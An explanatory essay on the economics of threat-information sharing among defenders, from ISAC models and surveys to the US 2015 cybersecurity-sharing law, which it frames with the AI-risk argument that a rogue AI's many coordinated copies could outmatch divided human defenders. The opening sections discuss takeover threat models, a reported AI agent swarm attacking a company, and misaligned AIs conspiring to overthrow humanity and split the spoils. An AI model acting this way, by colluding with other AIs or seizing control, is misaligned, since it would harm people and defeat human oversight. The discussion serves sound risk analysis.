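# Many defenders against one adversary: the costs of sharing information and acting together

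## Why one unified attacker might beat many defenders

In security, information sharing means that organisations facing a common danger tell each other what they know about it. For example, a bank passes the address of a malicious server to other banks, a health ministry reports an unfamiliar pneumonia to neighbouring countries, or one intelligence service warns another of a plot. Collective action means going further and acting against the danger together. Economists, historians and security researchers have studied both at length, largely because both fail so often.

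Information sharing and joint action among defenders fail because both have costs. The information-sharing cost is what a defender loses or risks by passing on what it knows, including exposure, liability, lost secrets and staff time. The coordination cost is the time, money, risk and lost freedom that defenders accept in order to act together. Much of the benefit of sharing goes to others, so a defender that counts only its own gains and losses will often keep quiet.

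In the debate on AI risk, some argue that these difficulties could cause humanity to lose to a rogue AI, even though humanity would have far more people and machines, at least at first. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and lawful users did not intend, outside their control. One AI model can run as many separate processes at once, called instances or copies.

### The argument and its published forms

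In steps, it runs as follows.

1. The defenders hold more people, computers and money than the rogue AI does.
2. They hold them in separate pieces, since firms, agencies and states each control their own and have their own interests and secrets.
3. This separation delays warning and response. What one defender learns reaches the others late or never, and joint action has to wait for negotiation.
4. The rogue AI's copies share aims and knowledge, so they avoid most of that delay.
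5. The AI's effective strength, meaning what it can bring to bear in time, may therefore exceed the defenders' effective strength.

The "may" in step 5 matters. Suppose the defenders hold twenty times the AI's resources and that strength adds up. Against a perfectly united attacker, they fall behind only if they use less than a twentieth of their resources in time. If the attacker uses only half of its own resources well, the threshold drops to a fortieth. So the argument works only if the defenders are very badly divided, the attacker is very well united, or the gap in resources is modest.

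*Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, a short article on AISafety.info, where specialists and volunteers answer common questions about AI risk, gives three reasons why outnumbering a rogue AI might not be enough to defeat it: the AI would process information faster, it could copy itself, and numbers help only those who coordinate. The article argues that coordination is much harder for people with diverse motives than for a system that can duplicate itself and inspect its copies' thoughts. Copies might even cooperate without exchanging messages, because each would know that the others reason exactly as it does.

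Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer could use the hardware that trained a model to run many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whose figure AISafety.info repeats, estimated that the first human-level AI could run as several hundred million copies on its training hardware, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is uncertain, and the same AISafety.info answer also gives "several million". Even at the larger figure, working-age people would outnumber the copies by at least ten to one until the copies acquired more hardware, so the outcome would depend heavily on coordination.

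The claim about speed rests on a remark by the researcher Andrew Critch that transistors fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. That ratio is a poor guide to how fast a model thinks, because each step of reasoning takes an enormous number of transistor operations. But the argument doesn't depend on speed or superhuman intelligence. A few hundred million workers of ordinary human skill who all wanted the same thing, and who could work through the internet, would be a serious opponent for any government.

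By September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had raised a related worry and called for the industry to slow down. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that use tools in a loop to take actions) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei warned that a more capable swarm could seize computers across the internet within six months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

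Step 4 conflates unity of command with unity of effort, which military thought treats as distinct. Unity of command means that one authority directs all forces and can enforce its orders. Unity of effort requires only that separate parties work toward one aim, without a common superior. Defenders against a rogue AI could hope for unity of effort at most, since nobody commands the banks, laboratories and armies of several states. Copies of an AI with identical aims would have unity of effort from the start, but they would not automatically have unity of command. They would need it whenever two copies read the same situation differently and one had to give way. Evidence from AI agents has begun to show how real copies behave.

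### Noticing, telling, agreeing, acting

Defenders can fail to coordinate in several ways, which have different remedies. Someone has to notice that something is wrong and tell the others. The defenders then have to agree on what is happening and who will do what, and act. A defence can break down at any of these stages even if all the earlier ones succeeded. A firm may see an intrusion clearly and tell no one, or fifty governments may accept the same warning and still wait for each other to move.

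Defenders may need to share information to notice an attack at all, because some attacks are invisible to any single victim. Suppose an intruder quietly tests the networks of ten firms. Each firm normally logs an average of one suspicious event a week, and this week each logs two. If the events are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events with a steady average rate, a firm's chance of logging no events in a normal week is 1/e, and its chance of logging exactly one is also 1/e. The chance of two or more is therefore 1 − 2/e, or about 26%. Because each firm sees this many events about one week in four anyway, none calls in investigators.

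Together, the ten logs contain 20 events, where 10 is normal. In a normal week, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.35%, or roughly one week in 290. A single firm would have to log five events in a week to have evidence about as strong. If the intruder has doubled the rate, a single firm will reach five in only about 5% of weeks, while the pooled count will reach 20 in about 53%. Pooling makes the evidence the firms already held useful, without better sensors or cleverer analysts.

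This result depends on harmless events occurring independently at each firm. If some harmless cause affects all ten firms at once, such as a university scanning the whole internet for a research project, the counts rise together and a total of 20 is much less surprising. If all ten have logged the same two events, the pool contains no more evidence than a single log and the figure goes back to 26%. Firms also have to report their quiet weeks. In an ordinary week, two or three of the ten will log two or more events by luck alone, so a centre that hears only from worried firms will see what looks like an attack nearly every week. Sending routine reports when there is nothing to report takes more staff time.

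The number of agreements needed to share information can grow much faster than the number of defenders. If every pair of parties needs a separate agreement on what they may share and how, n parties need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so 50 parties need 1,225 and 100 parties need 4,950. If each party instead signs one agreement with a central body, the number of agreements equals the number of parties.

A hub reduces the number of negotiations but doesn't resolve the parties' disagreements. It also collects everyone's secrets in one place, which makes it attractive to an intruder, and each member must trust the hub not to reveal its secrets to the other 49. Unless members also give the hub authority over them, it can produce unity of effort at best. Copies of one model would have an advantage at the agreeing stage because they would need no contracts. They would still need channels for their messages,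 and fifty copies make 1,225 pairs, just as fifty firms do.

### Weakest-link and best-shot problems

Whether extra defenders help depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in 1983, and Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer security using the example of a walled city. In a total-effort problem, the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In a weakest-link problem, the enemy will come over at the lowest point, so the least protected party determines everyone's safety. In a best-shot problem, there are several walls and only the highest matters, so one party's success is enough for all.

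When one breach ruins every defender, each added defender gives the intruder another way in. Suppose each defender independently has a 99% chance of keeping an intruder out. The chance that all of them succeed is about 90% with ten defenders, 61% with fifty and 37% with a hundred. Guarding a dangerous AI model against theft is like this when several organisations hold copies, because a thief needs only one copy.

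Detection, by contrast, tends to improve with more defenders. Suppose each defender has a 2% chance of spotting the intruder, and a single sighting is enough if everyone hears about it. The chance of a sighting is then 18% with ten defenders, 64% with fifty, and 87% with a hundred. Most of this benefit depends on defenders hearing about each other's sightings. If a sighting reaches any given other defender only one time in ten, each member of the group of fifty has about an 11% chance of either spotting the intruder or getting a warning. If sightings never reach anyone else, each defender has only a 2% chance, however many others there are.

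These calculations take each party's effort as given, whereas Varian models how much effort the parties will choose. Each party values the system's survival at v, pays c per unit of effort, and chooses its effort x to maximise its own payoff, P(F)·v − c·x. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system survives.

For example, suppose there are ten firms with v = 10 and c = 1, and the chance of failure is e^(−F), so it shrinks as effort rises.

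| | Failure chance when each firm decides alone | Failure chance at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot, identical firms | 10% | 1% |
| Weakest link, identical firms | 10% | 10% |
| Weakest link, one firm with c = 5 | 50% | 14% |

In the best-shot case, one firm does all the work and stops when more effort would cost it more than it gains. The other nine free ride, benefiting from that work while contributing nothing. The chance of failure is ten times what it would be if the working firm counted the benefit to all ten. In the weakest-link case, no firm can free ride, because doing less also reduces its own protection. Identical firms reach the joint optimum without coordinating, and adding more of them doesn't change the outcome. But if one firm's costs are five times higher, it stops early, the other nine have no reason to do more than match it, and all ten face a 50% chance of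 failure. The nine would gain by paying part of that firm's costs. Varian concludes that when costs are unequal, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm for which protection is very expensive.

Experimental evidence supports this difference in incentives. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute to a shared good one after another under each rule. As theory predicts, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Having many defenders helps most in best-shot tasks, such as finding an intruder or writing a repair, but each defender also has the most reason to leave those tasks to others.

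Real defences seldom depend only on the lowest or the highest contribution. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats these two rules as the ends of a range. Between them are "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations, where the lowest or highest contribution, respectively, matters more than the others but does not alone determine the outcome.

### The case that many AI systems would check one another

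So far the defenders have been people and their institutions, but they will also have AI, and the main reply to the argument starts from that fact. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the best statement of this reply in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power, not its absolute power. With what it has now, including an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is a poor and isolated state because others are stronger. Barak grants that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. In a world with many, he expects safety to last as long as the intelligence devoted to defence, measured roughly in computing power, dominates that devoted to attack. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard to carry out. For example, killing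 a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing them in many small ones.

Barak's argument directly addresses step 5, but it treats defence as a total-effort problem. He adds up the defenders' computing power as if one party held it, when in practice it is divided among rival companies and states. Steps 2 and 3 are about that division. He does allow that the safe ratio of defence to attack could change, and a heavy loss from division would be one reason for that.

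Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, treats separation as part of the defence. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He estimates that better air filtering, instant infection tests and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold. An attack might never begin if it seemed likely to fail even partly.

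His defence has three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It also must not control public information so fully that nobody bothers to prepare. The first precondition turns the weakness in step 2 into a strength, since fifty separate security forces are slow to agree but an attacker cannot capture them all by capturing one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues against relying on a single well-behaved AI, because there is no backup if its aims turn out to be subtly wrong, though the paper concedes that having many systems guarantees nothing by itself.

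In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam says he wants AI developers "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He says he would change his mind if he came to believe that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

The critics mostly doubt that the checking systems would be independent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that people vary enormously, but AI companies share training methods that may fail in the same way at the same time. All the systems in use may also derive from a few base models. Where technology favours attack, a small fraction of misaligned systems could do great harm even if most behaved well, which is the weakest-link problem. Kokotajlo, replying to Buterin in the forum thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors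 before the crisis, leaving no trustworthy rival of nearly equal ability. He adds that hardened networks would save France from sudden collapse but would not enable it to defeat the robot armies of the United States and China.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher in the same thread, thinks that if several independent AI systems exist and more than one is misaligned, the misaligned ones might conspire to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, asked why they would deal with each other rather than with people. One defector could inform on all the rest, and humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, while an AI breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it. Finnveden doubted that humans would make a generous enough offer, or that they could tell which accuser was honest once the AIs were far cleverer than humans. Davidson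 accepted that very capable AIs would probably learn to strike useful bargains and that humans might not.

Davidson's point implies that the conspirators face their own weakest-link problem, because every one of them has to keep silent. If each of five AI factions has an independent 10% chance of informing, the plot has only a 59% chance of staying secret, and with ten factions the chance falls to 35%. This calculation doesn't apply to copies of a single model, which would probably all inform or all stay silent.

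## Why competing firms hold back threat reports

Many industries already have a hub of the kind described above, called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which collects threat reports from organisations in one sector, analyses them and passes them on to the other members. The US government began promoting ISACs in 1998, when a presidential directive told officials to encourage the private owners of critical infrastructure to create them. According to *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), members were meant to tell each other about breaches and how to prevent them, and to receive warnings from government agencies.

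Joining an ISAC was voluntary, and so was reporting to it. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and his co-authors cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

### One report, from victim to member

Suppose a bank's security team finds that malicious software on an employee's laptop is sending data to an unfamiliar server. The server's address is a threat indicator, a technical sign of an attack that others can search for. Several people, most of them employees of the attacked bank, have to do some work before another bank can use the address.

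A bank's analysts must first pick the real intrusion out of many harmless alerts. The bank would pay for most of this detection work anyway to protect itself, but writing up the incident so that outsiders can understand it takes extra staff time.

The bank's lawyers then review the report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, they are likely to worry that the report might violate privacy law and that exchanging information with competitors might violate antitrust law. Managers may also fear that sales or the share price will fall if the news gets out. This stage adds legal fees and delay, and still leaves some risk. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) was meant to reduce all three.

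Next, someone removes identifying details. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues point out in *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) that reports in standard formats can leak names and email addresses, including those of the person handling the incident. They can also reveal what systems a firm runs and how well it protects them. Removing all this takes time and may also remove the context another bank needs to judge whether it faces the same danger.

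Once the bank releases the report, it loses control of it. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, describe two incidents at CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre in the US. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing details of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors, and cut ties with the centre. In the other incident, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

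Finally, the members have to decide whether the victim's report is accurate and relevant, search their own records for the address and block it. This is the only stage where the recipients bear most of the burden. The report can still do harm, because an attacker who sees it may try the same method on firms that haven't yet repaired the weakness.

### A game between two rivals

Two rival banks that each hold one threat report illustrate the incentive problem. A bank gains 5 from receiving its rival's report and loses 2 by disclosing its own. Each bank decides whether to disclose without knowing what the other will do.

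| | Bank B shares | Bank B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| Bank A withholds | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. So A does better by withholding, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium, where neither bank could gain by changing its own choice, is for both to withhold. Each then gets 0, when each would have got 3 if both had shared.

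Two copies of an AI with identical aims would not have this problem, and neither would two branches of one bank. Passing on a report would still cost the sender 2 and be worth 5 to the recipient, but both parties would count the cost and the benefit as their own, so each would see a net gain of 3.

Rival banks can also reach that gain if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each bank shares as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other withholds. Let δ be the weight a bank gives to the next round relative to the present one. Continued sharing is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), while withholding brings 5 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.4.

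In general, the threshold is what a bank loses by disclosing an incident divided by what it gains from a rival's report, here 2/5, or 0.4. If the loss were 4, the threshold would rise to 0.8. The threat to stop sharing therefore works better for routine incidents than for embarrassing breaches, unless reports of those breaches are also worth much more to rivals. The weight δ also includes the chance of another round, so a bank that expects to merge or leave the centre has less reason to share.

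All this assumes that each bank knows when the other has withheld something. But a member that reports nothing may have had a quiet month or may be hiding a breach. In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) extend the game to any number of firms and add a monitor, such as a government body or a research group, that publicly rates whether each firm has disclosed everything. The monitor sometimes accuses a firm that has disclosed everything and sometimes clears one that hasn't. They prove that firms can still sustain nearly full sharing if they care enough about the future.

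The threat to stop sharing for good works less well when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of withholding but wrongly accuses an honest firm 5% of the time, and any accusation ends the arrangement. In the two-bank game, the threshold for δ rises from 0.4 to about 0.51. Even if both banks are honest, sharing ends after about ten rounds on average. With ten honest firms, at least one is wrongly accused in 40% of rounds, and sharing lasts only two or three rounds on average. Naghizadeh and Liu's two-firm example avoids this by shifting future benefits from the suspected firm to the other, so an error doesn't end the arrangement.

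Naghizadeh and Liu also show that firms can manage without a monitor by announcing whom they suspect. This requires at least three firms, because a third has to identify which of two suspects withheld information. It also requires that a firm's own payoff not depend on the accusations it makes, since otherwise it could profit by lying. A practical weakness of both results is that they assume the monitor and the firms can detect, from outside and at no cost, breaches that a victim is trying to hide.

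### Withholding when disclosure is free

Sharing can break down even if disclosure costs nothing. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, neither firm gains customers when the other suffers a breach. Each firm chooses how much of its security knowledge to share, then learns the other's choice and decides how much to spend on security.

In the simplest version, a firm can use knowledge from the other firm in place of its own spending. Suppose each firm wants the protection that 10 units of spending would buy. Without sharing, each spends 10. If both share half of what they know, each needs to spend only 6.67, because half of the other's spending supplies the remaining 3.33. If firm A then stops sharing while firm B continues, B has to raise its spending to 10. A benefits from half of that and cuts its own spending to 5. Withholding therefore saves A 1.67 and costs B 3.33. B has the same incentive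 to withhold, and Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm shares anything in equilibrium, so both spend 10.

In this example, sharing makes protection cheaper but doesn't change how safe the firms are, because they take the whole benefit as lower spending. With other assumptions about how spending reduces risk, sharing can improve security or worsen it slightly. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its spending so far that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses. A government that wants stronger defences therefore can't assume that more sharing will provide them.

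Gordon and colleagues propose that the centre charge each member for the other members' losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect under full sharing. Each firm would then care about the others' breaches as much as its own, and if everyone behaved as intended, the expected charges and subsidies would cancel out. But the centre would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, and firms that are reluctant to report a breach are unlikely to supply that information.

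### Whether competition discourages sharing

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues argue that because companies compete, many are reluctant to share their own discoveries and mostly collect less important information from others. Gal-Or and Ghose reach the opposite conclusion, that sharing is worth more where firms sell closer substitutes.

In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares risks a leak that would scare away some of its own customers. Its sharing also raises demand for the rival's product, because customers have more confidence in a company that gets security help from a competitor. The rival responds to the extra demand by charging more, which lets the sharing firm charge more too, so the firm can benefit from helping its rival, which would normally be a mistake. Firms that sell near-identical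 products suffer most from price cutting, so they gain most from these higher prices.

The result depends on how customers react to sharing. If one firm's sharing lowered demand for the other's product, the firms would share nothing. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that the expected loss from leaks is small when firms share little, and that a firm's security spending doesn't draw too many customers away from its rival. These assumptions are most plausible for the firms they use as an example, which sell security software to large corporations. Those customers may well ask which sharing groups a seller belongs to, but people choosing a bank probably don't.

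Naghizadeh and Liu assume instead that a firm loses more from disclosure than it gains in trust. They cite two studies in which companies lost market value after announcing a breach. But those announcements were public, and a report to an ISAC is supposed to stay confidential, so the studies are better evidence of what a firm would lose from a leak than from sharing itself. Which assumption holds may vary by industry, and it matters for AI developers, which also sell close substitutes.

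None of these models can predict how much a particular centre's members will share. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to computer security and found that most leave out uncertainty about who the attacker is and what it can do. They also knew of hardly any use of such models in practice. The models are more useful for showing which facts would change a firm's decision, so that researchers can look for those facts among real members.

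### What members of the Swiss centre reported

For *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) surveyed members of MELANI-net, the Swiss national ISAC. In late 2017 they invited all 424 members of its closed user group to complete an online questionnaire, and 262 (62%) replied. The members were senior managers, vetted by the government, who were responsible for security at infrastructure companies and public bodies. Swiss law didn't require them to share anything. When one of them posted a threat on the internal message board, others could comment, and those who wanted details arranged to meet in person, sometimes over lunch.

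To measure proactive sharing, the researchers asked members to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI". To measure responses to others, they asked how often members commented on shared information, from never to every time. Other questions covered members' attitudes and expectations.

Members valued sharing more than they practised it. Their agreement that sharing was useful averaged 4.1 out of 5, but their agreement with statements about sharing frequently averaged only 2.7. Their average answer on how often they commented was between "rarely" (less than 10% of the chances they had) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

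The researchers then tested which attitudes were associated with more or less sharing among the 188 members with complete answers, controlling for factors including age, education, industry and length of membership.

| What the member believed or expected | Proactive sharing | Commenting on others' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | Less | Less |
| Others will help in return | More | More |
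| Sharing will bring better pay or job security | More | No clear link |
| Other members' knowledge is reliable and useful | More | No clear link |
| Sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | More |
| Sharing improves one's reputation in the group | No clear link | No clear link |

The link between effort and commenting was especially strong statistically. The link with expected help fits the repeated game, in which firms share because they expect others to keep sharing. But Mermoud and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so they claim only an association. Members who share often may receive more help and therefore come to expect it. Those who rarely share may find the process laborious because they have little practice.

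The survey results also call for caution because members described their own behaviour, and the 162 who didn't reply may have been the least active. The questions about burdens covered time and effort, not lawsuits, lost customers or leaks, and none covered whether a member's direct competitors belonged to the group. The survey therefore supports making reports easier to write and answer, but it can't settle the dispute over competition.

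Mermoud and colleagues advise governments to be careful about making sharing compulsory. Firms might technically comply with such a rule by sending reports that are late, irrelevant or false.

### Who contributes, and whether members are safer

More recent data show that much of the shared material is of limited use. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes a collection of about 6 million data items in STIX, a standard format for threat reports, from ten public sources between 2014 and 2023, with volume rising steadily in recent years. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) reports that about 38% of the items were substantially redundant, even among those from a single provider. It also cites a 2023 industry survey in which 69% of threat intelligence teams said they relied on news and media, which they can read without contributing anything.

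Counting reports is therefore a poor way to find free riders. Security software produces huge numbers of raw alerts, and a member can look generous by forwarding them without checking or explaining them, which leaves that work to the recipients. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring contributions by whether they are correct, relevant to the recipients, useful for identifying attacks, and new. In a test on antivirus companies' classifications of malicious software, this method identified low-quality contributions that a simple count would have rewarded.

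Good reports could still add a great deal, because different defenders see different things. According to *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023), Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators that two leading commercial vendors supplied for the same 22 attackers and found little or no overlap. This suggests that pooling reports would help, though some of the difference may come from errors. For now, many defenders buy from several providers instead. Another study cited in the paper found that they used an average of 7.7 providers, and some defenders can't afford the fees for that many.

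Researchers disagree about what keeps firms from sharing directly. *Sharing Is Caring* (2023), which draws on nearly ten years of open threat data, mainly blames unhelpful perceptions, such as exaggerated concern about confidentiality. It ranks free riding and other market problems second, but notes that a firm may be unable to solve those alone. Better information might be enough to change behaviour if perceptions are the main obstacle, but if the payoffs are, firms need something in return. Reittinger, Grill and Pernul take the second view in *Share and benefit* (2026). They interviewed 15 security professionals about possible incentives, and report that sharing between organisations remains limited even though it could save money on commercial intelligence.

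Whether members of sharing groups suffer fewer attacks is much less certain. Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre, claims that they do, reporting in *We found in almost every case…* that companies with a data breach were almost never members. But if only one health company in twenty belonged to the centre and membership had no effect, 95% of the companies with breaches would still be non-members. Health-ISAC also describes membership as evidence that a company is investing in protection, and that investment could by itself explain a lower breach rate.

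In a better-designed study, Sunil Wattal and colleagues followed more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015. They compared changes at hospitals that joined exchanges for patient records with changes at similar hospitals that did not. Joining reduced the likelihood of a breach by 35%, according to Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*. The hospitals exchanged medical data, not warnings about attacks, so the figure can't be applied to ISACs. But hospitals that joined also adopted more security software, whereas in the model by Gordon and colleagues, firms that share spend less on their own protection. Researchers could use the same method to compare firms before and after they join an ISAC, and measure how quickly each firm finds and removes an intruder.

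## The US threat-sharing law and its lapses

Some of the risks that made the bank's lawyers hesitate come from other laws, so a legislature can remove them. The US Congress tried to in December 2015 by passing the 2015 Act, which authorises companies to share threat information with each other and with government agencies, and protects those that do from several legal consequences. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

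### What the Act covers and protects

The Act covers threat indicators and defensive measures. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious reconnaissance, a vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. In the bank example, the malicious server's address would be an indicator, and a rule for blocking it would be a defensive measure. An account of what the breach cost the bank would not qualify, because nobody needs it to identify the threat.

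The section of the U.S. Code titled *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies share threat information even when other laws conflict, but a company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It can have someone check each indicator or use software that does so. The company only has to remove what it knows to be personal information when it shares, so an honest oversight doesn't break the rule. The removal requirement protects the public but makes sharing more expensive for the company.

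The other main clauses reduce costs.

| Protection | Cost it reduces | Cost it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators | Legal risk of passing on a report | Lawsuits over the breach itself |
| Exchanging indicators doesn't violate antitrust law | Fear that talking to a competitor will look like collusion | The competitor still benefits from the report |
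| Agencies must withhold indicators from public-records requests | Exposure through a journalist's or rival's request | Leaks and thefts |
| Governments may not use indicators to regulate or punish lawful activity | Fear that a regulator will act on the company's own report | Officials may still use reports to shape security rules and prosecute certain crimes |
| Sharing with the federal government doesn't waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege | Loss of legal rights over the information | Staff time spent writing and cleaning the report |

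Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a company is protected from lawsuits only if it follows the Act's rules. To keep that protection when it reports to the federal government, it must generally use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A company that sends an indicator straight to another agency may lose the protection.

In the game between two rival banks, disclosure cost each bank 2 and a rival's report was worth 5. If half of that cost was legal risk and the Act removes it, disclosure would cost 1. In a single round, each bank would still do better by withholding, since it would get 5 instead of 4 if the other shared. But in the repeated game, the weight a bank must give to the next round for sharing to be worthwhile falls from 0.4 to 0.2. So the Act should help most where companies already deal with each other regularly.

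Free riding remains legal because the Act creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one. A company that shares also gains no right to receive anything back. In 2022, however, Congress passed a law requiring certain companies to report serious incidents and ransom payments. The rule that would put it into effect missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

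### The government's automated exchange

The Act also required DHS to build a system that could receive indicators in real time and pass them on. In 2016 the department's cybersecurity agency, now called the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), launched Automated Indicator Sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes how it works. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment, and the machines can then exchange indicators directly. Participation is free, and CISA conceals who contributed each indicator, so the system reduces exposure and staff time as well as legal risk.

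Participation nevertheless fell sharply after 2020, according to yearly figures in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The volume column counts both indicators and defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
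| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

In a 2024 review, the inspector general attributed the decline in participation partly to CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors. The agency stopped promoting the exchange in May 2022 without explanation, as The Record reported in *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. It also planned an online marketplace to advertise the exchange, but reorganised its offices and never launched the marketplace. One major organisation learned of the exchange only through its own research. But participation had already halved between 2020 and 2021, so the pause in promotion can't account for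 most of the decline.

Volume fell 93% between 2020 and 2022 because a federal agency that had contributed about 9 million items stopped sharing, citing unspecified security concerns about transferring data from its own system. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million. The platform added more than 4 million items to each collection. If these were largely the same items, the total of 10.3 million counts most of them twice.

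Many of the indicators were also hard to use. In a review of 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing, the inspector general found that the shared information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participants later complained that they couldn't easily pick out the indicators relevant to their industry, and CISA has since added a score to help them filter. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those interviewed called the exchange useful, but participants who liked it may have been more willing to respond.

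Federal agencies also withhold some threat information, even though they don't compete for customers. Some share only with other agencies, and some decline to share because they fear jeopardising ongoing operations, according to Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain*. Others told CISA they were reluctant to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders.

### Whether the Act increased sharing

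Legal protection wasn't enough to keep members in the exchange, since the Act was in force throughout the decline in participation. The decline is weaker evidence about whether the Act increased sharing overall. The exchange mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, as the Congressional Research Service notes, while the Act protects private companies from lawsuits. Companies are also protected when they share with each other by other routes, so a company might leave the government's exchange and send more to its ISAC.

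*Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concludes that the Act has helped federal and other organisations share information. It notes that agencies wrote the required procedures, removed personal data and built sharing tools. These are signs of compliance, but they don't show how much companies would have shared without the Act. DHS was already developing the automated exchange under earlier legal powers.

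*The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry* (Yang, Kwon and Lee, 2020) comes closer to a comparison with and without the Act, though it measures financial performance rather than information sharing. It compares US cybersecurity companies with companies in other industries before and after the Act, using Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. The cybersecurity companies' Q improved relative to the others'. The gains went to large cybersecurity companies, whose sales growth also rose.

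Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that customers spent more on security once they could share. That would contradict the model by Gordon and colleagues, in which companies use shared knowledge to spend less. But anything else that increased demand for security products after 2015, such as a run of damaging attacks, could have produced the same result. The study also provides little evidence about safety, because the companies that gained sell security products, and their customers may or may not have suffered fewer breaches.

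### The lapses and their effects

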